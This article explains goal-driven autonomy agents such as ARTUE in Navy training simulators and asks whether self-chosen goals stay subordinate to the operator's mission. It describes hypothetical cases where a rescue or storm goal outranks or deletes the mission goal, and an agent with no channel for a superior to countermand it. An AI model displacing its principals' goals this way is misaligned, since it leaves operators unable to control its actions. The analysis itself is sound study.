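# Goal-driven autonomy agents in naval tactical simulations: ARTUE, its successors and the limits on self-chosen goals

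## The naval officer's task and the idea of an agent that sets its own goals

Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a model for software agents that can change their own goals partway through a task. A GDA agent carries out a plan and compares what it observes with what its planner predicted. When the two differ, it looks for a cause and may then adopt a new goal. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) and the company Knexus Research began work on such agents in 2009. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the model and the first agent to use it, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which played the part of a naval officer in a training simulator. GDA is part of a wider field called goal reasoning, which Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes as the study of agents that deliberate about and select their own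 objectives.

A naval agent gets its mission goal, such as escorting a ship to port, from an operator or scenario author. Any goal it later adopts without instruction is self-generated. A self-generated goal is subordinate if the agent pursues it only as far as it serves the mission or the operator's priorities, and drops it when it conflicts with them. Most experiments on ARTUE and its successors measured performance, which does not establish whether an agent's goals are subordinate. An agent can score well because its goals never came into conflict with its orders.

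### What a tactical action officer does

The tactical action officer (TAO) is the watch officer who directs the ship in combat from its command center. A lesson for junior officers in *Division Officer Training*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines the TAO as the commanding officer's representative for the use of weapons and the defense of the ship. The commanding officer designates each TAO in writing and usually grants authority to release weapons. A more junior watch officer runs the command center during peacetime steaming, but in wartime and at general quarters the TAO takes charge of it and carries out the commanding officer's orders.

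The work of a tactical action officer (TAO) mostly involves making sense of incomplete information. Stottler, Davis and colleagues, who built a tutoring program for TAOs in training, describe the officer as being in charge of the entire command-center watch team on a cruiser, destroyer or frigate, with duties in air, surface and subsurface warfare. In *This is the TAO…* (Okerman, 2019), officers aboard the carrier USS John C. Stennis say they assemble a picture from radars across the strike group, identify unknown contacts, determine which could be threats and stand ready to respond at any hour. Officers there typically need six to twelve months to progress from their first watch position to TAO. If the ship gets into trouble, the TAO and the officer of the deck are both accountable.

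The TAO has wide discretion, delegated by the captain. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025) describe the same arrangement in a newer version of the post for information warfare, in which the officer directly represents a warfare commander and formal directives ensure that the officer has and understands the commander's guidance. No set of orders can cover every case, because a submarine may be anywhere and an unidentified ship may turn out to be a fishing boat or an enemy. The officer has to form new objectives on the spot and keep them within what the captain would want. Written designation, guidance, accountability and access to the captain help hold a human TAO to that, but a program has none of these unless somebody builds them in.

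### The TAO Sandbox

ARTUE played this role in a simulator called the TAO Sandbox. Allen Munro and Quentin Pizzini developed it at the University of Southern California's Center for Cognitive Technology, with guidance from the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. According to *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009), the school has used it in its course for department heads since 2008. The simulator teaches anti-submarine warfare, and Munro, Pizzini and Bewley call it the "ASW Sandbox".

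Trainees work in teams on scenarios that instructors have written, and the instructors can replay the session afterwards. The trainees command ships, planes and helicopters, and can use sonar and sonobuoys (floating listening devices). The computer controls enemy submarines and various other vessels, some of which may be hostile. Auslander and colleagues list three typical missions: find and engage enemy submarines, identify every ship in an area to find a particular one, and escort a "mission essential unit" to a destination such as a naval base.

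The simulation attracted the NRL group because it hides information from the player, who does not know where the submarines are or who is aboard an unidentified ship. The difficulty came almost entirely from this hidden information, because the opponents were crude, at least in the 2009 version. Computer-controlled units tended to follow preset paths until a player's ship came within range, at which point they might fire a torpedo.

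The designers had built the simulator for people, with minimal support for software players, so Auslander and colleagues wrote an interface through which a program could command the trainee's vehicles and read the state of the scenario. They connected this interface to LIET, a free Knexus tool for linking agents to simulators and running experiments on them. LIET starts the Sandbox, translates its state into a form a planning program can read, and translates the resulting plan back into orders. The 2009 report describes this setup and the kind of trouble the researchers hoped to study with it, but contains no experiment on goals.

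### Planning, and a plan that goes wrong

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. A state is a complete description of the situation, including where each vessel is, how fast it is moving and whether anyone has identified it. Auslander and colleagues write S for the set of all possible states. An action turns one state into another, and a goal G is a set of states, any of which would count as success. The planner receives the goal, the initial state and the available actions, and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in G.

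Searching through individual actions soon becomes unmanageable, so many planners use knowledge of how people break a job into parts. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), the designer supplies tasks and one or more methods for splitting each task into smaller ones. The planner keeps splitting tasks until it reaches actions the agent can execute directly. "Identify this ship" might become "choose a free helicopter", "fly it to where the ship will be" and "look". The NRL group used an HTN planner called SHOP2 and modified it to reason about time because the Sandbox runs in real time.

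Their main example goes wrong at that middle step, flying to where the ship will be. To identify a ship, an aircraft has to come within visual range of it. The planner has only the ship's present speed and bearing, so it projects a straight course and sends a helicopter to meet the ship. Soon after the helicopter is assigned, the ship turns 180 degrees. The helicopter flies its route but never comes within sight of the ship, so the plan ends without the expected identification. Auslander and colleagues want the agent to explain the failure (the ship changed course) and produce a plan that corrects it.

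As an argument for agents that set their own goals, the example is a weak one. The goal was to identify the ship, it remains to identify the ship, and a second flight would do. The researchers also list situations that put more strain on the original goal:

- a torpedo destroys one of the agent's ships during a search for a submarine;
- a hostile ship, or the target itself, comes into view during routine identification;
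- a report arrives of a submarine sighting.

Here a better route to the old goal may be the wrong response altogether.

### The goal-driven autonomy model

GDA adds machinery for those cases to an existing account of how an agent plans while acting. In Aha's notation the environment is a tuple (S, A, E, γ). S is again the set of states and A the agent's actions. E is the set of exogenous events, meaning things that happen without the agent's doing, such as a ship's turn or a torpedo hit. The transition function γ describes how the world changes:

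γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2^S

The function takes a state and either an action or an event, and returns the set of states that could follow. This set is a member of 2^S, the collection of all subsets of S, so one action can have several possible outcomes. The agent reasons with a model of the environment, and that model may be incomplete or wrong.

The planner takes this model, the current state s and a goal g, and returns a plan, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and a matching list of expectations, ⟨x₁, …, xₙ⟩, where each xᵢ describes what should be true after action aᵢ. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) treats each expectation as a set of constraints on the state, for example that the helicopter is at a certain position and the ship is identified. A controller sends the actions for execution and performs four steps as results come in.

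1. Discrepancy detection compares the observations after an action with the expectation for it. Any violated constraint goes into a discrepancy, d.
2. Explanation generation takes d and the state and hypothesizes a cause, e.
3. Goal formulation takes d, e and the state and produces a new goal, g′.
4. Goal management takes g′ and the set of pending goals, Gₚ. It may add, delete or modify goals in the set, and it selects the one that goes to the planner next.

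The model does not prescribe algorithms for any of the steps, and it treats the planner as a black box. ARTUE is one implementation of the model. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes GDA more broadly as a way of managing a changing environment by reasoning about current and potential goals while planning and acting.

The operator's goal goes to the planner at the start of this scheme, but it is not among the listed inputs to goal formulation. In the torpedo case, two ships are searching an area and the planner expects both to reach their next positions. Only one arrives, and the agent explains the loss by assuming that a submarine is within torpedo range. Attacking looks right if the mission is to destroy submarines, but the surviving ship should withdraw at once if it is the vessel the whole mission exists to protect. The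 discrepancy, the explanation and the positions on the map could be identical in both cases, so an agent that formed its goal from those inputs alone would form the same goal under either set of orders. The model allows a designer to prevent this by writing the mission into the state description or the goal-forming rules, or by leaving the matter to goal management, but it does not require any of these.

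A more general formalism leaves the same freedom. Aha reports a version by Michael Cox in which a function β(s, g) → g′ takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be new. Although the existing goal is an input here, the definition does not require g′ to serve it, and Cox's model also allows goals to be deleted.

### Replanning and changing the goal

A survey by Swaroop Vattam and three co-authors, in the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning* edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), distinguishes replanning from goal reasoning. When a plan fails, a replanning system makes or repairs a plan for the original goal, whereas a goal reasoning system tries to form a new goal. One of the survey's examples of replanning is HOTRiDE, a planner for simulated evacuations of noncombatants. When an action fails, HOTRiDE traces which parts of its task breakdown no longer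 hold and plans those parts again, but it keeps the goal of evacuation.

Some planners come close to setting their own goals. In continual planning, people can give an agent further goals during a run. In oversubscription planning, the agent receives more goals than it can achieve and chooses which to attempt. The active goals can change in both cases, but people supply all of them.

Vattam and his co-authors illustrate a real change of goal with a fishing crew in the Gulf of Mexico who hear that a nearby oil rig has exploded and stop fishing to rescue the workers. The researchers consider this a far superior outcome, but they also say plainly that it falls outside the scope of the original mission. Most people would agree with both judgments, but the example works because readers share the crew's priorities and can assume that the boat's owner does too. The right choice is less obvious for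 a destroyer escorting a vessel through submarine-infested water, because it depends on what the captain ordered and would say if asked. A rescue goal is subordinate to the operator's priorities if those include rescue. Otherwise it is a departure from the mission, even if it is admirable.

The survey's reasons for letting an agent form goals vary widely in how closely they tie the agent to its mission. Graceful degradation ties it closely, as when an agent without time to submit a full report submits a draft instead. Responding to an anomaly that threatens the agent's interests ties it less closely, because somebody has to decide what those interests are. The survey also recommends that agents avoid future dead ends, and suggests that it may be desirable for them to widen the range of actions and goals open to them later. Doing so could serve almost any mission, but it could also compete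 with the present one for time and fuel. Another reason is that people who deal with a long-lived agent will expect it to respect social norms, which may differ from its orders.

### Goals that descend from a given goal

An older design avoids much of this difficulty. Soar, a general problem-solving architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, creates a subgoal whenever its reasoning reaches an impasse. Powell and colleagues describe agents of this type as repeatedly breaking down top-level goals into all the other goals they might pursue. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft, received a hierarchy of goals that encoded doctrine, missions and tactics.

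In a pure version of this design, every goal can be traced up the hierarchy to a mission that a person supplied, so a goal unconnected to the mission cannot arise. This does not guarantee good behavior, since a subgoal can serve its parent badly and the people who wrote the hierarchy can make mistakes. TacAir-Soar was not quite a pure version, because, as Aha notes, it also had bottom-up rules for handling interruptions.

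Powell and colleagues find the design restrictive. They expect an agent to be more robust in a changing environment if it represents how important each goal is and manages its pending goals explicitly. Aha objects to the labor involved. A complete goal hierarchy would remove any need to deliberate about goals, but someone would have to specify which goal suits every situation, and nobody can do that for a rich environment.

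A GDA agent can therefore adopt a goal that does not derive from the one it received. For example, an escort may need to shelter from bad weather, although sheltering is not a step in any method for escorting a ship. The agent gains this flexibility by giving up the guarantee that every goal is linked to the mission, which raises the question of whether its goals remain subordinate to that mission. The goal structure provides the link in the Soar-style design, but in a GDA agent something else must provide it, or it is left to chance.

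The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because human experts wrote the rules ARTUE uses to form its goals. People had therefore foreseen its possible goals too, at least by type, but they had not written down how each goal follows from the mission.

### Where a designer can impose subordination

The most direct way to limit an agent is to restrict the set of goals it can form. If no rule produces the goal of attacking a ship, the agent will not form it. The planner, SHOP2, imposes a second limit. Powell and colleagues assume that every goal ARTUE might pursue corresponds to some task that SHOP2 can break down, and a goal without such a task would lead to no action. Both limits are firm, but they don't vary with the mission, and a goal such as engaging a submarine can be the purpose of one mission and a disastrous distraction in another.

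The survey in Aha and colleagues describes several ways to manage pending goals. Under replacement, a new goal displaces the old one, so the mission goal is lost unless something restores it. A stack returns the agent to the interrupted goal afterwards, but the newest goal always goes first, however trivial it is. Other methods use rules, or weigh each goal's value against the effort needed to achieve it. ARTUE ranks its goals by a number that expresses importance, so whether it keeps pursuing the mission depends a good deal on who chose the numbers and whether they suit that mission.

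The score also directly shapes the behavior of an agent that learns. The survey mentions a GDA agent that learned by trial and error which goals to select, and notes that a human still guided it indirectly through the reward function. If an agent does not learn, the score determines only what an experiment can reveal. If a scenario awards points for rescuing a sinking vessel, its author has already made rescue part of the job, and an agent that breaks off its voyage to attempt the rescue will look successful. To detect an agent putting its own goal above the mission, a test must make the two conflict and lower the score when the agent chooses wrongly.

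An operator can also step in at different times, by approving goals in advance, adding or vetoing them during the mission, or criticizing the agent's choices afterwards. Aha points out that an operator who was always available could control the agent continuously, and that goal reasoning is relevant when one is not. The method is thus meant for the conditions in which a person is least able to correct a bad goal in time. The 2009 interface to the Sandbox was built for an agent acting on its own. It gave the program control of the trainee's ships and aircraft, and Auslander and colleagues describe no channel through which a superior officer could countermand an order during a scenario.

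## How ARTUE turned an unexpected storm into a new goal

ARTUE formed its goals from rules that experts had written beforehand, so anything that held it to its mission should show up in those rules or in how it chose among its goals. Iceberg, one of three scenarios that Molineaux and colleagues set for the agent in the TAO Sandbox, is a good place to look. In McKenney and Ruml's summary (*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, 2023), ARTUE commands a ship with the initial goal of transporting cargo. Lightning then strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises, so the agent also has to consider taking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. Powell and colleagues, who used Iceberg a year after Molineaux and colleagues, list its surprises as a fast-approaching storm, a newly formed iceberg and a nearby ship that starts to sink.

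Nobody orders the ship to shelter or to attempt a rescue, but most captains would want to do both, which makes the scenario well suited to an agent that changes its own goals. Sheltering and rescue both delay the cargo, so ARTUE needs a way to decide at each point which goal comes first.

Powell and colleagues write a fact as a property followed by the things that have it. For example, (storm-signs) means that the first signs of a storm are visible. They write goals the same way, because a goal is a fact that the agent is trying to make true. The mission goal is (at ship1 destination).

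### The plan and its expectations

ARTUE starts with the goal (at ship1 destination). Its planner, a variant of SHOP2, takes tasks as input rather than goals, so the designers gave the agent a fixed mapping from each possible goal to a task that accomplishes it (Molineaux and Aha, *Learning Unknown Event Models*, 2014). The planner splits the task of reaching the destination into the legs of a voyage and returns the actions with the state it expects after each one. The goal is true in the last expected state, so ARTUE can recognize when it has finished.

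Working out the expected states is harder at sea than in textbook planning, where an action makes some facts true and others false. Ships and storms move continuously. In *Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) extended a hierarchical planner to predict future states under continuous change, including nonlinear change. They added a "wait" action, which makes the planner account for the continuous effects in a given state.

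A storm that gathers speed shows why the nonlinear part matters. A front that moves at a steady speed v covers vt miles in t hours. If it also accelerates at a rate a, it covers

vt + ½at²

For illustration, a storm front that starts at 10 knots and steadily gains 6 knots every hour covers 32 nautical miles in two hours, whereas a linear projection gives 20. A planner limited to linear change would place the storm 12 nautical miles from its real position and treat the discrepancy as unexpected, even though it could have been calculated. On a benchmark problem, the researchers compared their planner with one that handled only linear change and with a hierarchical planner limited to discrete effects. The extra capability added overhead, but domain knowledge largely offset it.

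ARTUE's planner also predicts events. *Learning Models of Unknown Events* (Molineaux and Aha, 2013) defines an event model as a name, a set of preconditions and a set of effects. An event occurs as soon as all its preconditions hold, and its effects may trigger further events. The agent receives a new observation only after this chain ends. For example, if floating ice punctures a ship's hull and the resulting flooding stops the engines, ARTUE may observe only that the ship has stopped. Events are deterministic, so the agent's uncertainty comes only from facts it cannot observe. This makes it easier to work backward from an effect to its cause.

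ARTUE sets itself a new goal only when something happens that its model did not predict. If the model predicts a storm, the storm's arrival matches ARTUE's expectations, so no discrepancy triggers the steps that lead to a new goal. Any response to the storm then has to come from the planner, as part of delivering the cargo.

### Noticing the storm

Powell and colleagues report that ARTUE compares expectations with observations by set difference: it treats each as a set of facts, and the discrepancy is whatever does not match. Suppose that the ship has completed one leg of its voyage. With made-up coordinates, the expectation x and the observation o might be

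x = {(at-x ship1 40), (at-y ship1 20)}

o = {(at-x ship1 40), (at-y ship1 20), (storm-signs)}

and the difference is

o \ x = {(storm-signs)}

The ship is where the planner expected, but the planner did not predict the storm. The reverse difference, x \ o, contains facts that the planner expected but the agent did not observe, such as the presence of an escort that has sunk.

Missing facts need more care than extra ones. An agent cannot observe a submerged submarine, so failing to see one proves little about whether it is there. Molineaux and Aha separate facts that an agent will always observe when they are true from hidden facts, and absence is informative only for the first group.

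Set difference also doesn't separate important discrepancies from trivial ones. Powell and colleagues recorded each situation in the TAO Sandbox as 40 to 70 facts, many of them positions and velocities. They estimate that one to five of those facts are usually enough to identify the appropriate goal. A helicopter slightly off course and a hurricane both count as discrepancies, and later steps have to tell them apart.

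### Explaining what happened

The early ARTUE explained discrepancies with an assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), a technique Johan de Kleer published in 1986. An ATMS stores rules of the form "if A and B, then C" and labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the ATMS marks it as a "nogood" and removes every set that contains it from the labels. This lets a program keep several explanations until evidence eliminates some of them, instead of committing to one and starting over if it turns out to be false.

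For the storm this is almost trivial, because an approaching storm is the obvious assumption that would produce storm signs. The sinking vessel makes a better example. Suppose that ship2 stops dead in heavy seas, and that the stored rules allow two reasons for this. Either the ship is foundering or its crew has hove to, meaning that they have deliberately stopped to ride out the weather. The label is then

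(stopped ship2): {(foundering ship2)} or {(hove-to ship2)}

ARTUE next observes that the crew is lowering lifeboats. Under the stored rules, a crew does not abandon a ship that has merely hove to, so {(hove-to ship2)} becomes a nogood and foundering is the only remaining explanation. These facts and rules are illustrative, but an ATMS generally eliminates explanations this way.

Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, note that an accepted explanation may modify the agent's model of its environment. Once ARTUE has concluded that ship2 is foundering, it treats that as fact in all its later decisions.

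By 2014 Molineaux and Aha were describing a version of ARTUE that used DiscoverHistory instead of the ATMS. DiscoverHistory looks for a sequence of past events that would produce the observations. According to their 2013 paper, the designer no longer lists the assumptions the agent may make, and only specifies which types of fact are observable. The algorithm can then assume any initial value for facts of the other types.

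DiscoverHistory searches the record of the agent's actions and observations for an inconsistency, which is a fact that changes between two points with nothing in between to explain the change. For example, Ship2 was under way an hour ago and is now stopped. To repair the inconsistency, the algorithm can add an event to the history, remove one it had assumed, or change an assumption about the initial state. Each repair may create a new inconsistency, so the algorithm repeats the process until the history is consistent or it reaches a limit on search depth.

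In a plausible history, every event needs a cause. The algorithm cannot include the flooding of ship2 without a hole in the hull, and it must either find an event that made the hole or assume that the hole was there from the start. Events at the same moment must not contradict each other. If all the preconditions of an event hold, the history must include that event, so an explanation that includes the hole must also include the flooding. The 2013 paper reports that on one replanning task, an agent with this kind of explanation achieved its goals significantly more often than a version of the agent with the explanation step removed.

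### Principles: from a situation to a goal

Powell and colleagues call the experts' rules principles. Each one describes a situation in which the agent should form a certain goal, and it assigns the goal an intensity, a number that expresses how important the goal is relative to others. Iceberg needs rules along these lines:

(storm-signs) → (sheltered ship1), intensity 5

(foundering ship2) → (rescue ship2), intensity 4

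Powell and colleagues give the link between storm signs and shelter as an example of a rule that a trainable version of the agent might learn. The second rule follows the same pattern. All intensities here and below are illustrative.

The two rules look alike, but only the shelter rule serves the mission, since a ship that sinks can't deliver its cargo. The rescue rule doesn't help deliver the cargo and is instead justified by the duty to save life at sea, which the operator presumably accepts. An expert had these reasons in mind but wrote down only the conclusions, so ARTUE can't tell a goal that protects its mission from one that competes with it.

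An expert could put the mission into a rule's condition. One principle might give rescue an intensity of 4 in general, and another might lower it to 1 when the ship is carrying vaccines to an epidemic. But with ten types of surprise and ten types of mission, the expert may have to make a hundred judgments instead of ten. McKenney and Ruml describe ARTUE's principles as domain-dependent and its intensity levels as hard-coded, and they complain that most of the reactive behavior in GDA is hard-coded too.

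### The goal manager's choice

Molineaux and Aha describe the goal manager's rule in half a sentence: the manager enacts a goal with the highest current priority. If G is the set of pending goals and i(g) is the intensity of goal g, the choice is

g* = argmax i(g), over all g in G

In this example, the mission goal has an intensity of 2. Ship2 begins to founder while ship1 is in harbor, but ship2 stays afloat until the weather clears. The voyage might then go as follows.

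| Moment | What changes | Pending goals and illustrative intensities | Goal sent to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Nothing yet | (at ship1 destination) 2 | (at ship1 destination) |
| Storm approaches | (storm-signs) becomes true | (sheltered ship1) 5, (at ship1 destination) 2 | (sheltered ship1) |
| Vessel in trouble | ARTUE infers (foundering ship2) | (sheltered ship1) 5, (rescue ship2) 4, (at ship1 destination) 2 | (sheltered ship1) |
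| Storm passes | (storm-signs) becomes false | (rescue ship2) 4, (at ship1 destination) 2 | (rescue ship2) |
| Crew is safe | (rescued ship2) becomes true | (at ship1 destination) 2 | (at ship1 destination) |

Small changes to the intensity numbers make ship1 behave very differently, even though the program works as designed each time. If rescue has an intensity of 6, ship1 leaves harbor and heads into the storm. If rescue has an intensity of 1, ship1 waits for the weather to clear, steams past the sinking vessel, unloads its cargo and only then goes back for the survivors.

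The rule also always picks the goal with the highest intensity, so only the order of the values matters. Powell and colleagues define intensity, in the trainable version, as a fixed value proportional to the importance of satisfying the goal. But intensities of 500, 3 and 2.9 would give the same voyage as 5, 4 and 2, so in effect the experts wrote a ranking. A rescue that takes an hour ranks no higher than one that takes three days, and several lesser goals on the same course cannot jointly outweigh a single greater one. McKenney and Ruml argue that only a planner can properly estimate what each outcome would require in the circumstances, an objection that applies well beyond this scenario.

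The table also omits a difficulty with shelter. A ship satisfies (sheltered ship1) the moment it enters the harbor. If the manager removed the goal at that point, the next goal in the ranking would send the ship back out into the storm. Aha's survey of goal types distinguishes goals that refer to a single point in time from those that extend over a period, and shelter is only useful if it extends over a period. Somebody has to encode this, either in the goal itself or in a principle that keeps reinstating the goal while the signs of a storm persist.

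### Where the mission goal is in the meantime

While the ship shelters and then carries out the rescue, ARTUE leaves the mission goal pending because another goal has a higher intensity. When no such goal is left, ARTUE returns to the mission and makes a new plan, since the old one started from a different position. This is replanning in the strict sense, with the same goal and a new route.

To return to its earlier goal, the agent must recognize that the interrupting goal is complete. Powell and colleagues found that their trainable agent at first rescued the vessel but failed to switch to the goal of reaching port, because it had not yet learned that (rescued ship2) was a reason to move on. ARTUE's planner specifies the state in which each goal holds, which makes the end of a rescue much easier to detect.

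Descriptions of ARTUE suggest that the mission goal was one ranked goal among others, protected only by its priority, if at all. Molineaux and Aha's rule selects goals by priority and makes no exception for those that came from the operator. McKenney and Ruml, summarizing the 2010 agent, likewise say that the goal manager ranks goals by their intensity levels. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) gives a fuller account of ARTUE. In Paredes and Ruml's summary of that work, the agent decides which of its current and newly generated goals to pursue next.

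The general GDA model doesn't protect the operator's goal any better. In Aha's version, that goal goes directly to the planner, and the set of pending goals starts out empty. Read literally, the first self-generated goal to reach the planner would displace the mission goal, and nothing in the set would bring it back. An agent that is supposed to rescue a vessel and then head for port must therefore store its original goal somewhere, but the model leaves that to whoever builds the agent. The model also has no way of marking which pending goals came from a person. ARTUE's rule only selects among goals, so it neither gives the agent a reason to delete its mission nor forbids it from doing so.

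ARTUE seems more likely to postpone its mission endlessly than to delete it. In a busy shipping lane in a bad winter, a new distress call could come in each time ARTUE finishes a rescue. The ranking would justify every detour, and the cargo would never arrive. The rule doesn't limit how long the mission can wait, and the agent never adds up the delays.

Raising the mission goal's intensity would not solve this. At the highest intensity on the list, the mission would override every other goal and the ship would sail into the storm, while at a low intensity every other goal would override the mission. A captain would want a compromise, such as allowing the ship to stop for a rescue provided that it still reaches port by Friday. A single ranking cannot express that kind of constraint between goals. Aha acknowledges that GDA does not explicitly model constraints on goals. Nor does it model any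 process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan the agent cannot execute, such as sheltering in a harbor that turns out to be blocked. The NRL group's later model, the Goal Lifecycle, pairs each goal with a set of constraints and includes separate operations for deferring and dropping a goal.

The rescue is therefore not subordinate to the mission goal, because ARTUE delays the cargo when the two conflict. It may still be subordinate to the operator's wider priorities, which probably put lives above a delivery date. But that is true only to the extent that the experts who wrote the intensities judged those priorities correctly, and they made that judgment before they knew who the operator would be or what the ship would carry.

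### What a fixed list of goals can and cannot prevent

ARTUE chose when to form a goal, but people had decided in advance which types of goal it could form and how those types ranked. With the two principles above, the agent can only pursue its mission, shelter or carry out a rescue. Powell and colleagues consider this a weakness, since the agent cannot respond to a situation for which nobody has written a rule. They are right, but removing this limit would also remove the guarantee that the agent forms only the types of goal people have chosen.

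A fixed ranking is also easy to inspect. Ten types of goal form 45 pairs, so a reviewer could check before a mission whether the right goal ranks higher in each pair. If the answer depends on the mission, as it does for rescue and cargo, a fixed ranking is not enough for that pair.

None of this helps if the agent is wrong about what is happening. Suppose that ship2 has only stopped and ARTUE concludes that it is sinking. The principle applies, rescue outranks the cargo, and the ship makes a long detour to help a crew that is in no danger. The opposite mistake is worse, because ARTUE forms no rescue goal and the crew drowns. An enemy who knew the rules could also stage a shipwreck to draw an escort away from the vessel it is protecting. In each case, the experts would have endorsed ARTUE's choice of goal if its beliefs had been true.

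DiscoverHistory does not remove this risk, because it stops searching once it finds a consistent explanation, which can still be false. Sometimes it finds no explanation because its model lacks the event that occurred. Molineaux and Aha extended ARTUE to handle this case. Their extension, FoolMeTwice, lets the search resolve an inconsistency by assuming an unknown event, but with a penalty of 10, against 1 for an ordinary repair, so that the search favors events already in the model. It then compares situations in which the unknown event may have occurred with those in which it did not, infers the event's preconditions and adds the event to its model. In simulated navigation tasks, FoolMeTwice produced plans that were significantly more efficient to execute than those of versions that did not learn.

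Molineaux and Aha capped the depth of the searches at 50 steps and report that each took less than 600 seconds. Ten minutes is acceptable in a simulation that can be paused, but a ship making 15 knots would cover two and a half nautical miles in that time. FoolMeTwice also learns only about events. It may discover what causes ice to break away from a berg, but it does not create principles about what to do next, so the experts' list of possible goals does not change.

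A badly set intensity is harder to catch than a false explanation. If ARTUE wrongly believes that ship2 is sinking, it will probably find out on arrival, when it sees the ship safely afloat. That observation conflicts with its expectations and triggers a new round of explanation. But suppose ship2 really is in trouble, another vessel is already alongside to help, and ship1 is carrying the vaccines. If the experts wrote only the general principle for rescue, ARTUE diverts ship1, reaches ship2 on schedule and takes the crew aboard. Its operator would have told it to keep going, but every expectation in the plan comes true, so ARTUE detects no discrepancy and has no reason to reconsider.

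## ARTUE against agents whose goals could not change

An agent that could not change its goals would have delivered the vaccines on time, but with any other cargo it would also have sailed past the sinking ship. Molineaux and colleagues, and later Klenk and colleagues in a fuller study, compared ARTUE with such agents. Klenk and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerned performance rather than subordination, was that GDA enables an agent to respond more effectively to unexpected events in complex environments.

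### The two fixed-goal agents

PLAN1, the simpler of the two baselines, makes one plan before it starts and carries it out whatever happens. REPLAN watches for discrepancies, as ARTUE does, and makes a new plan when it finds one, but it always plans for the goal it received at the start.

When the ship that the helicopter was sent to identify turns around, PLAN1 flies the helicopter to an empty stretch of sea and finishes with the ship unidentified. REPLAN detects that the identification did not happen and sends the helicopter out again. ARTUE could do no better than REPLAN here. McKenney and Ruml, who later built their own naval test, compare PLAN1 to a warship that patrols a fixed rectangle, and REPLAN to one that leaves its rectangle to protect a nearby cargo ship that comes under attack, then patrols a new rectangle from there.

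By McKenney and Ruml's account, Molineaux and colleagues claimed that only GDA drops four assumptions of classical planning at once:

- actions have certain outcomes;
- nothing changes except through the agent's own actions;
- changes happen in discrete steps;
- the agent's goals stay fixed.

REPLAN can recover from many violations of the first two by replanning after each surprise, and the third depends on the planner. Comparing ARTUE with REPLAN therefore mostly tests the fourth.

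ARTUE's advantage over REPLAN may not come only from changing goals. ARTUE also explains discrepancies, while Klenk and colleagues call REPLAN, their second baseline, a "discrepancy-based replanner", which suggests that it reacted to the mismatch without working out a cause. An agent that infers that a hidden submarine is nearby can route its ships around the danger and keep its original goal. If REPLAN could not make that inference, some of ARTUE's advantage came from understanding the situation better. Separating the two effects requires a third agent that explains discrepancies but never changes its goal.

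### Submarines and mines in the TAO Sandbox

In Scouting, the agent's mission goal is to identify nearby ships. A submarine it does not know about then attacks. McKenney and Ruml describe the attack as adding a second goal, to identify and destroy the submarine.

Suppose the torpedo sinks a ship on its way to identify an unknown vessel. PLAN1 continues with the rest of its plan, and the vessel stays unidentified. REPLAN detects that the ship is missing and assigns another. It does not hunt the submarine, because destroying submarines is not a step in identifying surface ships. ARTUE can infer from the loss that a submarine is present and, if its principles rank an attack above identification, it hunts the submarine before returning to the unknown ships.

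The agent in SubHunt is assigned the mission of finding and destroying a submarine, whereas in Scouting the agent itself generates the goal of destroying one. ARTUE's ranking does not depend on whether a goal is assigned or self-generated. In SubHunt the agent also has to sweep the mines that the submarine lays. Powell and colleagues, who reused the scenario in 2011, also list a nearby ship in distress among the things the agent must respond to.

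A replanner is at less of a disadvantage in SubHunt than in Scouting. It already has the goal of destroying the submarine, and it can plan a course around any mine it detects. But it has no reason to clear a mine that is not in its way, or to help the ship in distress. Much the same is true in Iceberg, the third naval scenario. A replanner whose model includes the damage a storm can do might delay the cargo or take a longer route, but it would still be planning only to deliver the cargo, and no such plan would include a rescue.

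### Unseen threats in Battle of Survival

The fuller study added Battle of Survival, an open-source real-time strategy game in which players direct units around a map, gather resources and fight. Klenk and colleagues ran three scenarios in it, which Paredes and Ruml describe. The agent's actions were small movements, such as moving a harvester one step, and its goals were larger tasks, such as bringing the harvester back to base.

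In Resource Gathering, the agent may know only some of the places where it can collect resources, and a titanium deposit could lie closer to its base than the one it knows. The saving can be large. If the known deposit is 12 steps from base and the undiscovered one is 5, a round trip takes 24 steps or 10, so in 120 steps a harvester brings home 5 loads from the first or 12 from the second. (These distances are illustrative.)

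Whether switching deposits counts as a change of goal depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is to gather titanium, a replanner can send the harvester to the nearer deposit without changing the goal, but if the goal specifies the distant deposit, the replanner has to keep going back there. A narrowly worded goal therefore puts a fixed-goal agent at a disadvantage that has little to do with the mission's real purpose.

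Escort is harder because the agent does not know where the enemy units are until one attacks, and by then it is too late to deploy defenses. Paredes and Ruml give the example of a harvester returning home when the agent has reason to believe that an enemy is nearby. It may be better to send defenders before the harvester continues. A GDA agent needs an earlier discrepancy to prompt this, such as the unexplained loss of another harvester.

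In Exploration, some paths turn out to be impassable, which can make a goal unreachable. PLAN1 cannot respond to a blocked path. REPLAN can look for another route, but if there is none, it still has a goal it cannot achieve. An agent that can change its goals can drop that one and pursue another.

An agent should give up a goal only if it cannot reach it. If it wrongly concludes that every route is blocked, the same ability to give up that helps it in Exploration will lead it to abandon a mission it could have completed. Testing for this mistake would require a scenario with routes that look closed but are open.

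### The results

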